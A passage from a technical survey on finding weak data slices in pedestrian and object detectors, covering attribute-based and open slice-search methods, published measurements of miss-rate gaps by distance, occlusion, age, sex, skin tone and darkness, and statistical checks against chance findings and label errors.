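All five of the worst slices include "not blurry", which is odd, because a sharp image should make detection easier. The label is also very unreliable. Only about 48% of the crops that CLIP labeled "not blurry" were sharp, while 71% of those it labeled "blurry" were blurry. The denominator in the correction, *p* + *q* − 1, is therefore only 0.19, so an observed gap of two percentage points becomes a corrected gap of more than ten. If both shares were five points lower, which is within the uncertainty of a check of 60 crops, the corrected gap would be more than twenty. The role of partial occlusion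 is more believable, because that attribute came from the dataset's own labels, not from CLIP.

The correction can go badly wrong, as it did in a test on railway images where the model's average error rate was 64%. For young people with dark skin, Gannamaneni and colleagues list a corrected rate of 100% but a difference of 46 percentage points from the average. These figures imply that the formula returned an impossible rate of about 110% and that the program capped it at 100%. A tester should treat a corrected rate as a reason to collect better labels for that slice, not as a measurement.

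### Fixed attributes or open search

On the CelebA portraits, Gannamaneni and colleagues also ran DOMINO, Spotlight and SVM-FD, which trains a simple classifier on CLIP embeddings to separate the model's failures from its successes. They compared each method's top slice with the five worst slices according to the human labels. They measured overlap as the number of images in both slices divided by the number in at least one.

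| Method | Images in top slice | Error rate | Share of all the model's errors | Overlap with the five known slices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DOMINO | 11,726 | 62% | 64% | 0.13–0.24 |
| Spotlight | 4,050 | 92% | 33% | 0.31–0.32 |
| SVM-FD | 2,642 | 43% | 24% | 0.11–0.16 |

DOMINO put almost two thirds of all errors into one slice and described it with phrases such as "a photo of the vocalist person". Gannamaneni and colleagues doubt that a single concept could explain so many failures. SVM-FD's description, "a photo of a person wearing a hat", was correct but omitted the second attribute that made the model perform much worse on some hat wearers than on others. Spotlight gave no description, and the researchers could not tell from the images what set its slice apart.

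The comparison favors the fixed list because it judges the methods against slices that the list can describe. Spotlight's slice had an error rate of 92%, well above the 69% for women wearing hats, so Spotlight may have found a real weakness that the list can't describe. Gannamaneni and colleagues concede that their method can find weaknesses only along the chosen dimensions, while the others could find more novel ones, but they add that this helps only if somebody can understand the slice. The two approaches could be used in sequence. An open search would find a cluster of failures, a person would suggest what the images share, and the tester would add that property to the list and measure it.

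The Systematic Weakness Detector also covers only missed objects. Describing false alarms would require covering almost anything that might appear on a street, such as mailboxes or shadows.

### Letting a language model propose the attributes

In HiBug2, Chen and colleagues use GPT instead of experts to write the list of attributes. They show it pairs of images from the dataset and ask which attributes distinguish them. They also ask which properties could make the task difficult, such as those that lead to badly placed boxes. The resulting attributes cover the object, the background and the whole image, for instance the amount of clutter behind a car. GPT then labels every image, and a search similar to SliceLine's checks combinations of three attributes with at least ten examples.

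Chen and colleagues applied HiBug2 to four detectors on cars and pedestrians in KITTI, a public driving dataset. They counted a slice as weak if its average IoU was at least 0.2 below the detector's overall average. YOLOv8 had 4,808 weak slices, and CO-DINO had the fewest of the four, with 2,014. The slices overlap heavily and many differ in only one attribute, so these counts overstate the number of separate problems. A developer still has to reduce the slices to a list short enough to work through.

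The detectors had much the same weaknesses. Chen and colleagues compared the worst tenth of the slices for each detector and found an average overlap of 86%, against 31% for three image classifiers. They conclude that detection failures come mostly from the difficulty of the task. If so, a test set built from one detector's errors should remain useful for its successor. The result also supports the earlier warning about using one detector to find test cases for another.

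Chen and colleagues also tried to predict weak slices that the dataset did not contain. One method replaced an attribute of a known weak slice with a similar one. YOLOv8's performance on the resulting slices was 64.6% below its overall level. GPT also guessed difficult combinations without any information about the model's errors, and the drop on those was 18.0%. The errors were therefore a much better guide than general knowledge for detection. In image classification, GPT's guesses produced the larger drop, 18.4% compared with 7.6% for attribute replacement.

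Fine-tuning the detector RTMDet-X on 500 new images from its worst slices raised its mean average precision on a separate test set from 0.651 to 0.683, while 500 random images raised it only to 0.655. This is good evidence that the slices reflected real weaknesses, because slices that were weak only by chance would have offered no advantage over random images. Developers who improve a model this way need new images of the same kind to test it.

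HiBug2 does not correct for wrong labels. Chen and colleagues expect a few mistakes to have little effect on a slice's average. The CelebA results give reason to doubt this, although GPT may label more accurately than CLIP. In a slice of ten objects, two mislabeled objects make up a fifth of the average.

Newer tools rely more on language models. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool that lets users write any criterion in ordinary words and has a language model pick out the matching examples. With a similar tool for images, a tester could search for pedestrians carrying something large without first adding that attribute to the metadata. *GH-ESD* (2025), which addresses object detection, argues that clusters and fixed attributes work well for whole images but not for single objects, where failures often depend on context and position, such as a person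 standing in front of a shop window full of mannequins. Its system uses a vision-language model to suggest explanations tied to parts of the image, then tests them statistically.

These models are also weak at judging position. *AutoVDC* (Vasa, Ramadwar and colleagues, 2025) used them to look for annotation errors in two driving datasets. Without further training, the models recognized wrong object types well but had trouble judging whether a box was in the right place. A tester can therefore probably rely on them more for "wears dark clothing" than for "half hidden behind the van". Checking for annotation errors is also useful before any search for weak slices, because a wrong ground-truth label looks exactly like a detector error.

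### Generating images of rare cases

All of these searches need examples of the failure. Metzen, Hutmacher and colleagues (2023) point out in *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups* that systematic errors are most likely in situations that are rare in the training data, which a test set is also unlikely to contain. Their method, PromptAttack, creates the missing images. A tester lists dimensions such as color and weather, and combinatorial testing selects combinations of their values. A text-to-image model generates several images of each combination, and PromptAttack ranks the combinations by how badly the classifier performs on them.

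In one experiment, Metzen and colleagues looked for minivans that classifiers mistake for other vehicles. Five dimensions gave 18,720 combinations. They tested 1,230 of these, enough to include every possible combination of three values, and generated 16 images for each. One classifier reliably recognized ordinary minivans and those with a single unusual feature. But of 1,000 images generated to show the rear view of a small orange minivan in front of a snowy forest, it classified 300 as snowplows. Metzen and colleagues suggest that snowplows are more often orange and surrounded by snow, and that a rear view hides the absence of a plow. A test set covering only pairs of values could have missed this failure.

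Generated images don't always match their prompts. If the image model draws a snowplow when asked for a minivan, the program counts the classifier's correct answer as a mistake. Metzen and colleagues reduce this risk by using the median over 16 images and giving extra weight to the word "minivan". Some groups of images, such as those with a particular spatial layout, are also hard to describe in a prompt.

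They also tested the classifiers on 16 real photographs, selected from a large web collection, that matched the description of the orange minivan. The classifiers mistook between six and eight of these for snowplows, so the weakness also appears on real images. However, the generated images can badly understate how often the error occurs. One classifier, ConvNeXt-B, made the mistake on only 1% of the generated images and on six of the 16 photographs. Sixteen photographs are too few for a precise rate, but a tester who relied on the generated images would have concluded that this classifier had no problem with orange minivans in the snow.

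## What slicing has shown about pedestrian detection

Slice discovery, like the other ways of choosing test data, takes extra work, which is worthwhile only if average scores hide weaknesses large enough to matter. Published measurements show such weaknesses for distant and half-hidden pedestrians, for children and in darkness, while the gaps by sex and skin tone are small or inconsistent. Most of these studies predate 2025 and tested older detectors, but one from 2025 includes newer models.

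### Distance

Lyssenko, Gladisch and colleagues (2021), in *From Evaluation to Verification*, measured the effect of distance in the CARLA simulator. They trained a segmentation network, which assigns a class such as "road" or "pedestrian" to every pixel. Their test set had 486 daytime images with 1,196 pedestrians, 2 to 120 meters away. For each pedestrian, they calculated the IoU between the pixels the network labeled as a person and the pedestrian's true pixels. The average IoU fell roughly in a straight line with distance, so the overall average understated performance on near pedestrians and overstated it on distant ones.

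Part of this decline probably comes from the measure. If the network misses the outermost pixel on every side of a rectangular figure of 40 by 120 pixels, the IoU is 0.93. The same error lowers the IoU of a 10 by 30 figure to 0.75. A lower IoU at long range therefore does not necessarily mean that the network misses more people.

Lyssenko and colleagues also propose a stricter measure, the greatest distance up to which every single pedestrian reaches a chosen IoU δ:

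$$d_\delta = \max\{\,d : \text{every pedestrian within distance } d \text{ has IoU} \geq \delta\,\}$$

The result was 33 meters for an IoU of 0.5 and 54 meters for 0.15. With a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and braking at 6 m/s², a car can stop within 33 meters from about 62 km/h. But the result depends on the single worst-detected pedestrian, so one wrong label can change it. One very low score at about 52 meters came from an error in the ground truth, where one box contained two people at very different distances. The training and test images also came from the same simulated town, so the network might do worse in unfamiliar streets.

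### Hidden pedestrians and crowds

In *Performance Limiting Factors of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection*, Bayzidi, Smajic and colleagues (2022) examined 21 factors and judged that nine of them, including distance, limit detection. They tested six networks on a synthetic dataset of more than 200,000 samples and on CityPersons, a set of about 3,500 real street images. They counted a factor as limiting if recall changed with it and the change did not simply follow how common each level of the factor was in the data. They excluded pedestrians more than 50 meters away to make the effects of factors other than distance easier to see.

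Bayzidi and colleagues found that occlusion had the strongest effect on pedestrian detection. Their list of influential factors also includes box height, fog, wet streets and crowding, which they measured by how much a pedestrian's box overlaps those of other people. Three more factors describe the strength of edges in the image. One is the edge around the person's outline, which is weak when, for example, someone in a black jacket stands in front of a dark building. Brightness and contrast did not make the list, although the researchers caution that more balanced training data could change this. They made some of these decisions by inspecting graphs, and included the outline factor despite its low correlation with recall. Because they report curves and correlations instead of slice scores, the study ranks the factors but does not show how many people a detector misses.

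The CityPersons benchmark shows the size of the occlusion gap more clearly. Its standard score covers only a "reasonable" subset of pedestrians who are at least 50 pixels tall and at least 65% visible, so missing more heavily hidden pedestrians doesn't affect it. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (Feifel, Franke and colleagues, 2025) lists the log-average miss rates of ten detectors. RepLoss, from 2018, had a rate of 10.9% on the reasonable subset and 52.9% on pedestrians who were less than 65% visible. F2DNet, from 2022, had rates of 8.7% and 32.6%. The gap was 42 percentage points for RepLoss and 24 for F2DNet, whose miss rate was still almost four times as high on the less visible group.

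The miss rate also depends on which part of the body is hidden. Khoshkdahan and colleagues used labels for 17 body points and averaged the results of their eight detectors at a confidence threshold of 0.25. The miss rate was 21.1 percentage points higher when a hip, knee or ankle was hidden than when it was visible. The difference was 12.2 points for shoulders, elbows and wrists, and 4.7 for the eyes, ears and nose. A parked car typically hides the legs and leaves the head visible, which is worse for detection than the reverse. These figures don't isolate the effect of one joint, since a car that hides an ankle usually hides the knee as well.

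### Sorting misses by what the pixels show

Feifel and colleagues object to the reasonable subset for another reason. It leaves out some people directly in front of the car, and most of those it includes are far away. They presented their alternative at a workshop in July 2022 and posted it online in 2025. It uses the segmentation labels of CityPersons, which record what every pixel shows, to sort the pedestrians into five categories:

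1. A program calculates what share of each true box the pedestrian's own pixels fill. If the share is below 60%, the person may be partly hidden.
2. The program then checks what else is in the box. Objects such as cars, plants and signs indicate environmental occlusion, and other people indicate crowd occlusion. If both are present, the case can count as ambiguous.
3. Everyone else is in plain view. People at least 190 pixels tall belong to the foreground and the rest to the background.

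A height of 190 pixels corresponds to a distance of about 22 meters. Feifel and colleagues derived this distance from the braking distance of a car at 30 km/h on a low-grip surface, plus processing time and a safety margin. The validation set has 348 pedestrians in the foreground, 1,269 in the background and 932 in the three hidden categories.

They also divide false alarms into boxes of the wrong size, boxes in slightly the wrong place, and ghost detections, which have nothing to do with any real person. They consider ghost detections the most disruptive for an automated car. The score for a category *P* is

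$$\text{FLAMR}_P = \exp\left(\frac{1}{9}\sum_{c}\log \text{MR}_P(c)\right)$$

where $\text{MR}_P(c)$ is the miss rate for that category at confidence threshold *c*. The nine thresholds correspond to between 0.01 and 1 false alarm per image. In one version of the score, only ghost detections count as false alarms. Feifel and colleagues trained four detector designs 11 times each, with these average results:

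| Design | Reasonable subset | Background | Foreground | Foreground, ghost version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPN-ResNet-50 | 11.6% | 12.4% | 4.5% | 1.9% |
| CSP-ResNet-50 | 11.0% | 11.2% | 5.2% | 2.2% |
| MDLA-UP-34 | 10.5% | 10.4% | 4.7% | 2.8% |
| BGC-HRNet-w32 | 9.1% | 9.0% | 3.8% | 1.6% |

All four designs score better on nearby pedestrians than on the standard measure, but their ranking changes. MDLA-UP-34 is second best on the standard score but worst in the last column, and FPN-ResNet-50 moves from last place to second. A developer choosing between these two by the standard score would probably pick the one that is worse at finding people just ahead of the car.

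With a low enough threshold, 37 of the 44 trained detectors found all 348 people in the foreground, and the other seven missed one each. Thresholds this low also produced many false alarms, and the lowest rate Feifel and colleagues report is 0.48 ghost detections per image. By the 3/*n* bound, a detector that found all 348 people could still have a miss rate of up to about 0.9%, and the real limit is higher because the researchers chose the thresholds on the same images.

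### Children

Among groups of people, the largest gap is between adults and children. Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Bias Behind the Wheel*, ran eight detectors on 8,311 images from CityPersons, BDD100K and EuroCity Persons. Annotators labeled 20,115 pedestrians, all at least 50 pixels tall with little or no occlusion, as adults or children. Only 591 (2.9%) were children.

| Detector | Miss rate, adults | Miss rate, children | Ratio |
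|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade R-CNN | 5.1% | 26.6% | 5.2 |
| Faster R-CNN | 5.2% | 26.1% | 5.0 |
| YOLOX | 12.6% | 42.5% | 3.4 |
| CSP | 37.7% | 50.4% | 1.3 |
| Average of all eight | 23.8% | 43.9% | 1.8 |

An average can conceal how often a detector misses children. Cascade R-CNN misses more than a quarter of them, but its weighted average miss rate for adults and children together is about 5.8%, only 0.6 points above its rate for adults alone. Better detectors don't have smaller gaps between the two groups here. The gap is 21 points for Cascade R-CNN and 13 for CSP, which misses far more people overall.

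*Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (Brandao, 2019), an older study with a much smaller sample, found a difference in the same direction. All 24 detectors in the study missed children more often than adults. The sample had 589 labeled boxes, of which 7%, or about 41, showed children. Brandao counted only near pedestrians with little or no occlusion, to separate the effect of age from that of small boxes.

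Li and colleagues suggest that small boxes explain much of the gap, but they do not compare children and adults of the same height in pixels. Such a comparison would help a developer decide what to fix, but the gap would matter even if box size explained all of it. A child half as tall as an adult is as many pixels tall at 20 meters as the adult is at 40, so a detector that needs a certain number of pixels leaves the car half as much distance to react. Most of the children SMIRK missed were also far away.

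### Sex and skin tone

Across all images, Li and colleagues found an average miss rate of 21.5% for women and 20.3% for men, a difference that is not statistically significant. The two rates were almost identical by day. At night they were 36.6% for women and 33.2% for men, and six of the eight detectors had significantly higher miss rates for women. Averaging over day and night therefore hides most of the nighttime gap, which is still much smaller than the gap for children. The study does not establish the cause, which could be clothing or height as well as sex.

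The result for skin tone changed between versions of the study. According to King's College London's *Driverless cars worse at detecting children and darker skinned pedestrians say scientists*, detection was just over 7.5% more accurate for people with light skin. Most of the difference came from two detectors. *Children and people with darker skin face higher street risks*, a news summary, reports that YOLOX was 30.71% and RetinaNet 28.03% less likely to detect darker-skinned people, while the other six detectors did equally well on both groups.

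In the revised paper, the average miss rate is 30.2% for light-skinned pedestrians and 29.7% for dark-skinned ones, which is not a significant difference. RetinaNet's gap has reversed, and it now misses 8.3% of light-skinned pedestrians and 4.4% of dark-skinned ones. The revised results do not support the claim that these detectors generally miss more people with dark skin. They cover only 789 dark-skinned pedestrians, all from BDD100K, so they do not rule out a gap in other detectors or places.

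### Darkness, in images and on the test track

Darkness had a much larger effect than sex or skin tone. In Li and colleagues' study, the average miss rate for adults was 18.8% by day and 37.7% at night. The average rose from 8% to 13% for the four general object detectors and from 29% to 63% for the four specialized pedestrian detectors. Training data may explain much of this difference. Khoshkdahan and colleagues used versions of ALFNet, CSP and MGAN trained on CityPersons, which contains only daytime images. If Li and colleagues' versions had the same training, three of the four specialized detectors were trained without any nighttime images.

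Tests of complete cars also show a large effect. Hsu (2023), in *Verification and Validation of Machine Learning Applications in Advanced Driving Assistance Systems*, analyzes tests of 11 cars from model year 2020, carried out under NHTSA's supervision. Each car approached an adult mannequin at 40 km/h on a track without street lighting. The mannequin either crossed the road, from the near or the far side, or stood or walked in the car's lane with its back to the car. Hsu recorded whether the car gave a collision warning. Adding up the results for all 11 cars gives these totals:

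| Light | No warning, pedestrian crossing | No warning, not crossing | All runs without a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 8 of 104 | 8 of 86 | 8% |
| Night, high beam | 17 of 96 | 15 of 95 | 17% |
| Night, low beam | 27 of 81 | 23 of 71 | 33% |

The mannequin's direction made a large difference for individual cars, but it seems to make no difference in the totals because the cars' opposite weaknesses cancel out. In daylight, one car never warned of a crossing pedestrian in six runs but always warned of one who was not crossing. Another warned in all 11 runs with a crossing pedestrian but in only one of five without. The cars also differed in the dark. Two of them warned in 36 of 37 daytime runs but in none of 22 runs with low beams, while three others never failed to warn with low beams.

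Hsu defines the recorded times as times to collision, so a larger value means an earlier warning. By day, the averages were 1.6 to 1.8 seconds for pedestrians who were not crossing and 1.1 to 1.3 seconds for those who were, which suggests that the cars warned earlier about pedestrians who were not crossing. Hsu instead concludes that the cars took longer to detect them. The night results also fit the time-to-collision reading, since the averages with low beams were shorter than by day.

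When a car gave no warning, its software may still have detected the mannequin and judged that no warning was necessary. The tests also did not vary clothing. Several owner's manuals warn that the system may fail if clothes blend into the background or hide the shape of the body, but they don't give miss rates. The other evidence on clothing is indirect, such as the effect of weak outlines in Bayzidi and colleagues' study and the slice of people in dark clothing that a search found in BDD100K.

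### Rare cases and difficult cases

Testers can miss weak slices if they look only among the rarest conditions, which in most datasets include children and night scenes. Gannamaneni, Houben and Akila (2021) showed this in *Semantic Concept Testing in Autonomous Driving*, using the CARLA simulator. They trained five copies of a segmentation network on 7,394 simulated images. They then placed each of the simulator's 26 human figures in the same spot, 12 meters ahead of the car, and compared the IoU for each figure with how often it had appeared in training.

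How often a figure appeared in training did not match its IoU well. One adult figure was common in training and had a high IoU, but a much rarer adult had about the same IoU. A child figure that appeared as often as the first adult had a lower IoU, perhaps because the child figures are only about half as tall. A tester who chose figures by rarity would have examined the rare adult and overlooked the child.

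When Gannamaneni and colleagues repeated the test at night, which none of the training images had shown, the IoU fell for every figure. For the children it was consistently below 5%, even though the figures stood under a streetlight. The experiment covers one simulated town, and the researchers did not retrain the network with a different mix of figures, so it does not show how much data a rare group needs.

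Real images also contain common groups that are harder to detect. In Khoshkdahan and colleagues' data, three quarters of the pedestrians have straight elbows, yet the detectors' miss rate is 4.9 points higher for them than for pedestrians with bent elbows. Pedestrians seen from behind are the smallest of the three viewing-direction groups, yet the detectors miss them least often. King's College London attributed the original skin-tone gap to a shortage of dark-skinned people in the training data, but the revised figures show no average gap. Rarity is therefore a good reason to check whether the training data contains a condition at all, but if it does, the tester has to measure the error rather than infer it from rarity.

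### Gaps in newer detectors

Khoshkdahan and colleagues' measurements from 2025 include YOLOv12, a general object detector published that year. They compare pedestrians whose legs are straight and close together, which usually means that they are standing, with people in other leg positions. They also compare side views with back views. These results are for a confidence threshold of 0.25:

| Detector | Overall miss rate | Extra misses, legs together | Extra misses, side view rather than back | Extra misses, left ankle hidden |
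|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade R-CNN | 5.6% | 1.7 points | 2.5 points | 6.4 points |
| F2DNet | 11.4% | 2.9 points | 4.8 points | 11.7 points |
| YOLOv12-X | 18.9% | 12.1 points | 2.8 points | 32.9 points |
| YOLOv12-S | 19.8% | 11.4 points | 3.7 points | 32.7 points |
| YOLOv12-S, fine-tuned on CityPersons | 22.9% | 5.4 points | 7.9 points | 20.9 points |
| Average of all eight | 22.5% | 6.8 points | 6.3 points | 22.7 points |

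Side views matter because they often show people crossing the road. Pedestrians who appear small in the image do not explain the gap, because the average difference between side and back views grew from 6.3 to about 7.7 points when only pedestrians more than 110 pixels tall were counted. The difference for leg position barely changed.

Cascade R-CNN, an older design, has the smallest gap in each column. Khoshkdahan and colleagues conclude that better detectors are generally less biased. This is true of their results when gaps are measured in percentage points. Cascade R-CNN misses fewer people in every group, but its gaps are no smaller than average relative to its overall miss rate. Its gap for leg position is 30% of its overall miss rate, the same as for the average of all eight detectors. Its gap for side views is 44% of its overall miss rate, compared with 28% for the average.

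Fine-tuning YOLOv12-S on pedestrian images cut the gap in its miss rate between leg positions from 11.4 to 5.4 points, because the detector got worse at finding the easier group, pedestrians whose legs were not together. About 39% of the pedestrians have their legs together, so the miss rate for each group can be worked out. It hardly changed for people with their legs together, from about 26.8% to 26.2%, but rose for everyone else from about 15.4% to 20.8%.

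When every prediction is counted regardless of confidence, however, fine-tuning lowered the miss rate from about 8.9% to 3.6% for people with their legs together and from 4.1% to 3.3% for the others. The fine-tuned network apparently finds more pedestrians but gives many of them low confidence scores, so using the same threshold for both versions makes the comparison unfair. A fairer comparison would set each version's threshold to produce the same number of false alarms, then report each group's miss rate as well as the gap between them.

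## How to tell a real weak slice from chance or confusion

Brandao's comparison of children and adults used about 41 labeled children, and a search through combinations of attributes produces many even smaller slices. A small slice can have a high miss rate by chance, and a large one may consist of repeated views of the same few people, contain wrong labels, or have a high miss rate because of a property that its description doesn't mention. A developer who acts on such a slice may collect the wrong data.

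### How uncertain a small slice is

Suppose a detector misses 10% of all the pedestrians in a test set, and 6 of the 30 who carry umbrellas. The miss rate for the umbrella slice is 20%, twice the overall rate. The simple margin of error for large samples is unreliable with so few misses, and the Wilson interval is a better choice:

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

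Here $\hat{p}$ is the observed miss rate, *n* is the number of pedestrians, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 6 misses among 30 pedestrians, the interval runs from about 10% to 37%. The detector may miss more than a third of people with umbrellas, or it may miss them at a rate no higher than for other pedestrians. For 60 misses among 300, the interval is 16% to 25%, so chance is no longer a plausible explanation.

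Small slices can also look better than they are. *The missing link* (2021), which develops a safety case for perception, tests a detector on KITTI images with a car ahead. The detector failed in 5.2% of 1,479 ordinary frames and 4.5% of 67 crowded ones, but the upper limits at 99% confidence are 6.7% and 11.0%, so it may do worse in crowds. The crowded slice apparently had only three failures, and the Wilson formula would put its upper limit at about 16%.

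A tester can calculate in advance how large a slice must be to reveal a weakness. *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (2020) plans sample sizes so that a system with a low enough failure rate has at least an 80% chance of passing. The same calculation works for weak slices. If the overall miss rate is 10% and the test wrongly flags an average slice 5% of the time, the tester needs about 70 independent pedestrians to have an 80% chance of flagging a slice with a true miss rate of 20%. For a true rate of 15%, the tester needs about 250.

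### Repeated frames and repeated failures

Video makes a slice look larger than it is, because frames of the same person are not independent. The divisor in the earlier formula for the effective number of frames, $1 + (m-1)\,\rho$, is called the design effect. With *m* = 20 frames per pedestrian and a correlation of ρ = 0.8 between their errors, the design effect is 16.2, so 2,000 frames of 100 people carry about as much information as 123 independent frames. For a miss rate of 20%, the margin of error is then 7 percentage points, compared with 1.8 if all 2,000 frames were independent. Longer recordings hardly help, since 200 frames of each person would give 20,000 frames but only as much information as about 125 independent ones.

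The correlation is hard to estimate in a small slice, and different pedestrians from one drive may share the same wet street or dirty lens. Resampling whole drives deals with both problems. A program draws drives at random from the test set, with replacement, until it has as many as the original. It calculates the slice's miss rate from those drives and repeats this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. If every interaction comes from a different drive, the program can resample interactions instead.

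For example, a slice might contain 60 pedestrians, ten from each of six drives. If the detector misses seven in one drive and one in each of the others, it misses 12 in total, or 20%. The Wilson interval is 12% to 32%, entirely above the detector's overall miss rate of 10%. Resampling the drives gives a wider interval, 10% to 40%, because a third of the resamples leave out the bad drive and have a miss rate of 10%, the same as the overall rate. The tester should find out what happened on that drive before attributing the misses to the property that defines the slice. Even the wider interval is unreliable, because resampling so few drives tends to produce intervals that are too narrow.

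Programs that generate test scenarios have a similar problem, because a search that has found one failure often goes on to find slight variations of it. A hundred failures in simulated fog may therefore amount to a single problem. *scenoRITA* (2021) describes a generator for testing Apollo, Baidu's driving software. The generator groups collisions by eight features, including the car's position and speed and the type and size of the object it hit, and removes the duplicates. *Dynasto* (Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues, 2026) groups failures more coarsely, by the sequence of events that led to them, such as another car cutting in and then braking. This reduced roughly 200 distinct failures of each driving controller to about 12 patterns. According to *A Survey on Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving Systems in High-Fidelity Simulation* (2021), how to count failing scenarios is an open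 question.

In simulation, the test itself can also be at fault. Humeniuk and colleagues discard a collision if the other vehicle cut in or braked without leaving a safe distance. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) object in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* that many test methods create situations that no vehicle could handle. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) counts a failure as valid only if it occurs in all three simulators used. A tester who finds a weak slice in simulated images can check that the pedestrians are visible and that the detector also misses them in another simulator.

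### Searching through many slices

The more slices a program examines, the more will look weak by chance. Nine attributes with two values each, such as day or night, define 18 slices with one condition and 144 with two. Gannamaneni and colleagues counted these 162 slices in a synthetic test of their Systematic Weakness Detector. If a perception model had no weak slices, a test at the 5% significance level would still flag about eight of the 162. Adding combinations of three attributes would raise the total to 834 and the expected number of false findings to about 42.

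If each of 162 slices contained 30 pedestrians and the true miss rate were 10% in all of them, about 12 slices would have six or more misses by chance. The worst would typically have about eight, a miss rate of 27%. The umbrella slice's six misses among 30 are therefore weaker evidence if a program picked that slice from 162 than if the tester had asked about umbrellas in advance. A search also exaggerates real weaknesses, because it favors weak slices in which chance added more misses.

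The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of slices examined. With 162 slices, each is tested at about the 0.03% level, and a slice of 30 pedestrians needs 11 misses instead of 7 to be flagged. The tester needs about 190 pedestrians instead of 70 for an 80% chance of flagging a slice with a true miss rate of 20%. The correction requires little extra data when there are few tests. According to *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* (2021), testing two perception subsystems takes 2.15 to 2.46 times as much data as testing one. Using a separate test set for each subsystem doubles the data needed, and the correction accounts for the rest.

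The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict than Bonferroni. It uses each slice's p-value, the probability of a result at least as bad if the slice were average. It sorts the 162 p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest *k* for which the *k*-th p-value is at most *k*/162 times 5%, and reports the first *k* slices. On average, at most 5% of the reported slices are false findings if the tests are independent or related in certain ways. Overlapping slices can violate this condition, but Bonferroni works for any overlap.

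A correction has to cover every choice that the search makes. *GH-ESD* scores how well each object fits a description such as "bicycle partly hidden by a person", then checks whether errors become more common as the fit improves. It fits lines to many small groups of objects, some with as few as five members, and keeps the steepest slope, which can easily be large by chance. Even so, this test agreed slightly better with expert-defined slices than a fixed error threshold did. A version that requires a statistically significant correlation performed about equally well and remained stable under the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. Usefully, a description can remain undecided, as happened with cars heavily hidden by trees, which were too few to confirm or reject that slice.

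Examining fewer slices also helps. In the same study, HiBug2 produced 3,666 slices by combining attributes, while GH-ESD produced 102. A language model judged 36% of HiBug2's slices and 74% of GH-ESD's to be related to the experts' slices.

A minimum slice size removes the most erratic miss rates but doesn't make the remaining ones precise. SliceLine's default minimum of 32 allows intervals almost as wide as the one for umbrellas. With HiBug2's minimum of ten, two misses in ten give an interval of 6% to 51%. The tester should apply the minimum to the number of independent pedestrians, not frames, and list smaller slices as untested, since they may include rare dangers.

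Testing on fresh data gives the clearest answer. The tester sets aside some of the drives before the search, or records new ones, and then tests only the slices that the search reported, without changing their definitions. Of eight slices that passed a 5% test by chance, on average only 0.4 would pass again. Picking the worst slices exaggerates their original miss rates, but not the new ones.

### Separating night from distance

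A slice that is still weak on fresh data has a high miss rate, but its description may not identify the cause. Night, distance, small size and occlusion often occur together. In the following example, darkness has no effect on the detector. It misses 5% of near pedestrians and 40% of distant ones, by day and by night:

| | Near pedestrians | Distant pedestrians | Misses | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
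| Day | 800 | 200 | 120 | 12% |
| Night | 400 | 600 | 260 | 26% |

The miss rate is more than twice as high at night because the night recordings contain three times as many distant pedestrians. More night images of people close to the car would not solve the problem. Comparing day and night separately for near and distant pedestrians shows no difference in miss rate. But this comparison becomes impractical with many attributes, since five attributes with four levels each create 1,024 groups, most of them probably empty.

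Gannamaneni, Mock and Akila (2023), in *Assessing Systematic Weaknesses of DNNs using Counterfactuals*, compare individual pedestrians. They ask a counterfactual question, which is what would have happened if one thing, such as the pedestrian's appearance, had been different. They approximate the answer by finding another pedestrian who looks different but is otherwise similar.

They used 24,424 simulated pedestrians from the CARLA images of the earlier experiment with 26 human figures. For each pedestrian in the smaller of two groups, a program finds the most similar one in the other group. It judges similarity by distance from the car, visible share of the body, number of pixels, box size and horizontal position, each scaled to run from 0 to 1. It discards pairs that are more than 0.2 apart and averages the difference in IoU over the rest. Figures 9 and 23 had the lowest average IoU, and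 the researchers compared them with the four best figures:

| Better figure | IoU gap to figure 9 | Gap in matched pairs | IoU gap to figure 23 | Gap in matched pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.163 | 0.009 | 0.183 | 0.222 |
| 8 | 0.156 | 0.051 | 0.176 | 0.238 |
| 24 | 0.174 | 0.023 | 0.193 | 0.221 |
| 26 | 0.183 | −0.027 | 0.203 | 0.240 |

Figure 9's disadvantage nearly disappears in matched pairs, so it probably scored badly because it appeared more often in difficult situations. The results for figure 4 support this, since its pedestrians had an average IoU of 0.41 in situations that resembled figure 9's and 0.60 in the others. Training on more images of figure 9 would therefore be an inefficient remedy. Figure 23's disadvantage grows after matching, which makes its appearance a likely cause. The training data also contained only half as many examples of it as of figure 26.

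Matching can account only for recorded attributes. The difference in IoU between random pairs had a standard deviation of about 0.35. Matching on a single attribute reduced this by at most 13%, and each additional attribute helped less. Much of the variation therefore remains unexplained, and some could come from unrecorded properties, such as contrast with the background. The researchers also left out pedestrians with an IoU of 0, whom the network missed completely. They measured IoU on the network's own training images and gave no margins of error for the gaps.

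With real recordings, a tester can match pedestrians at night with pedestrians of similar height, visibility and position by day, then compare how many the detector missed. A controlled experiment gives better evidence because it changes only one thing. For example, a tester can render the same scene by day and by night, or use the same mannequin on a test track in both conditions.

Matching can also remove part of what the tester wants to measure. For example, if each child is paired with an adult of the same height in the image, the result no longer includes the effect of children's smaller size, so the tester should also report the unmatched gap.

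### Errors in the ground truth

Wrong reference labels can create a weak slice that no improvement to the detector will remove. Suppose the detector misses 5% of real pedestrians at night, but 10% of the boxes in the night slice contain no person because annotators mistook bushes or signs for people. The detector correctly finds no one in these boxes, but the scoring program counts each one as a miss. The measured miss rate is then 14.5%, almost three times the true rate.

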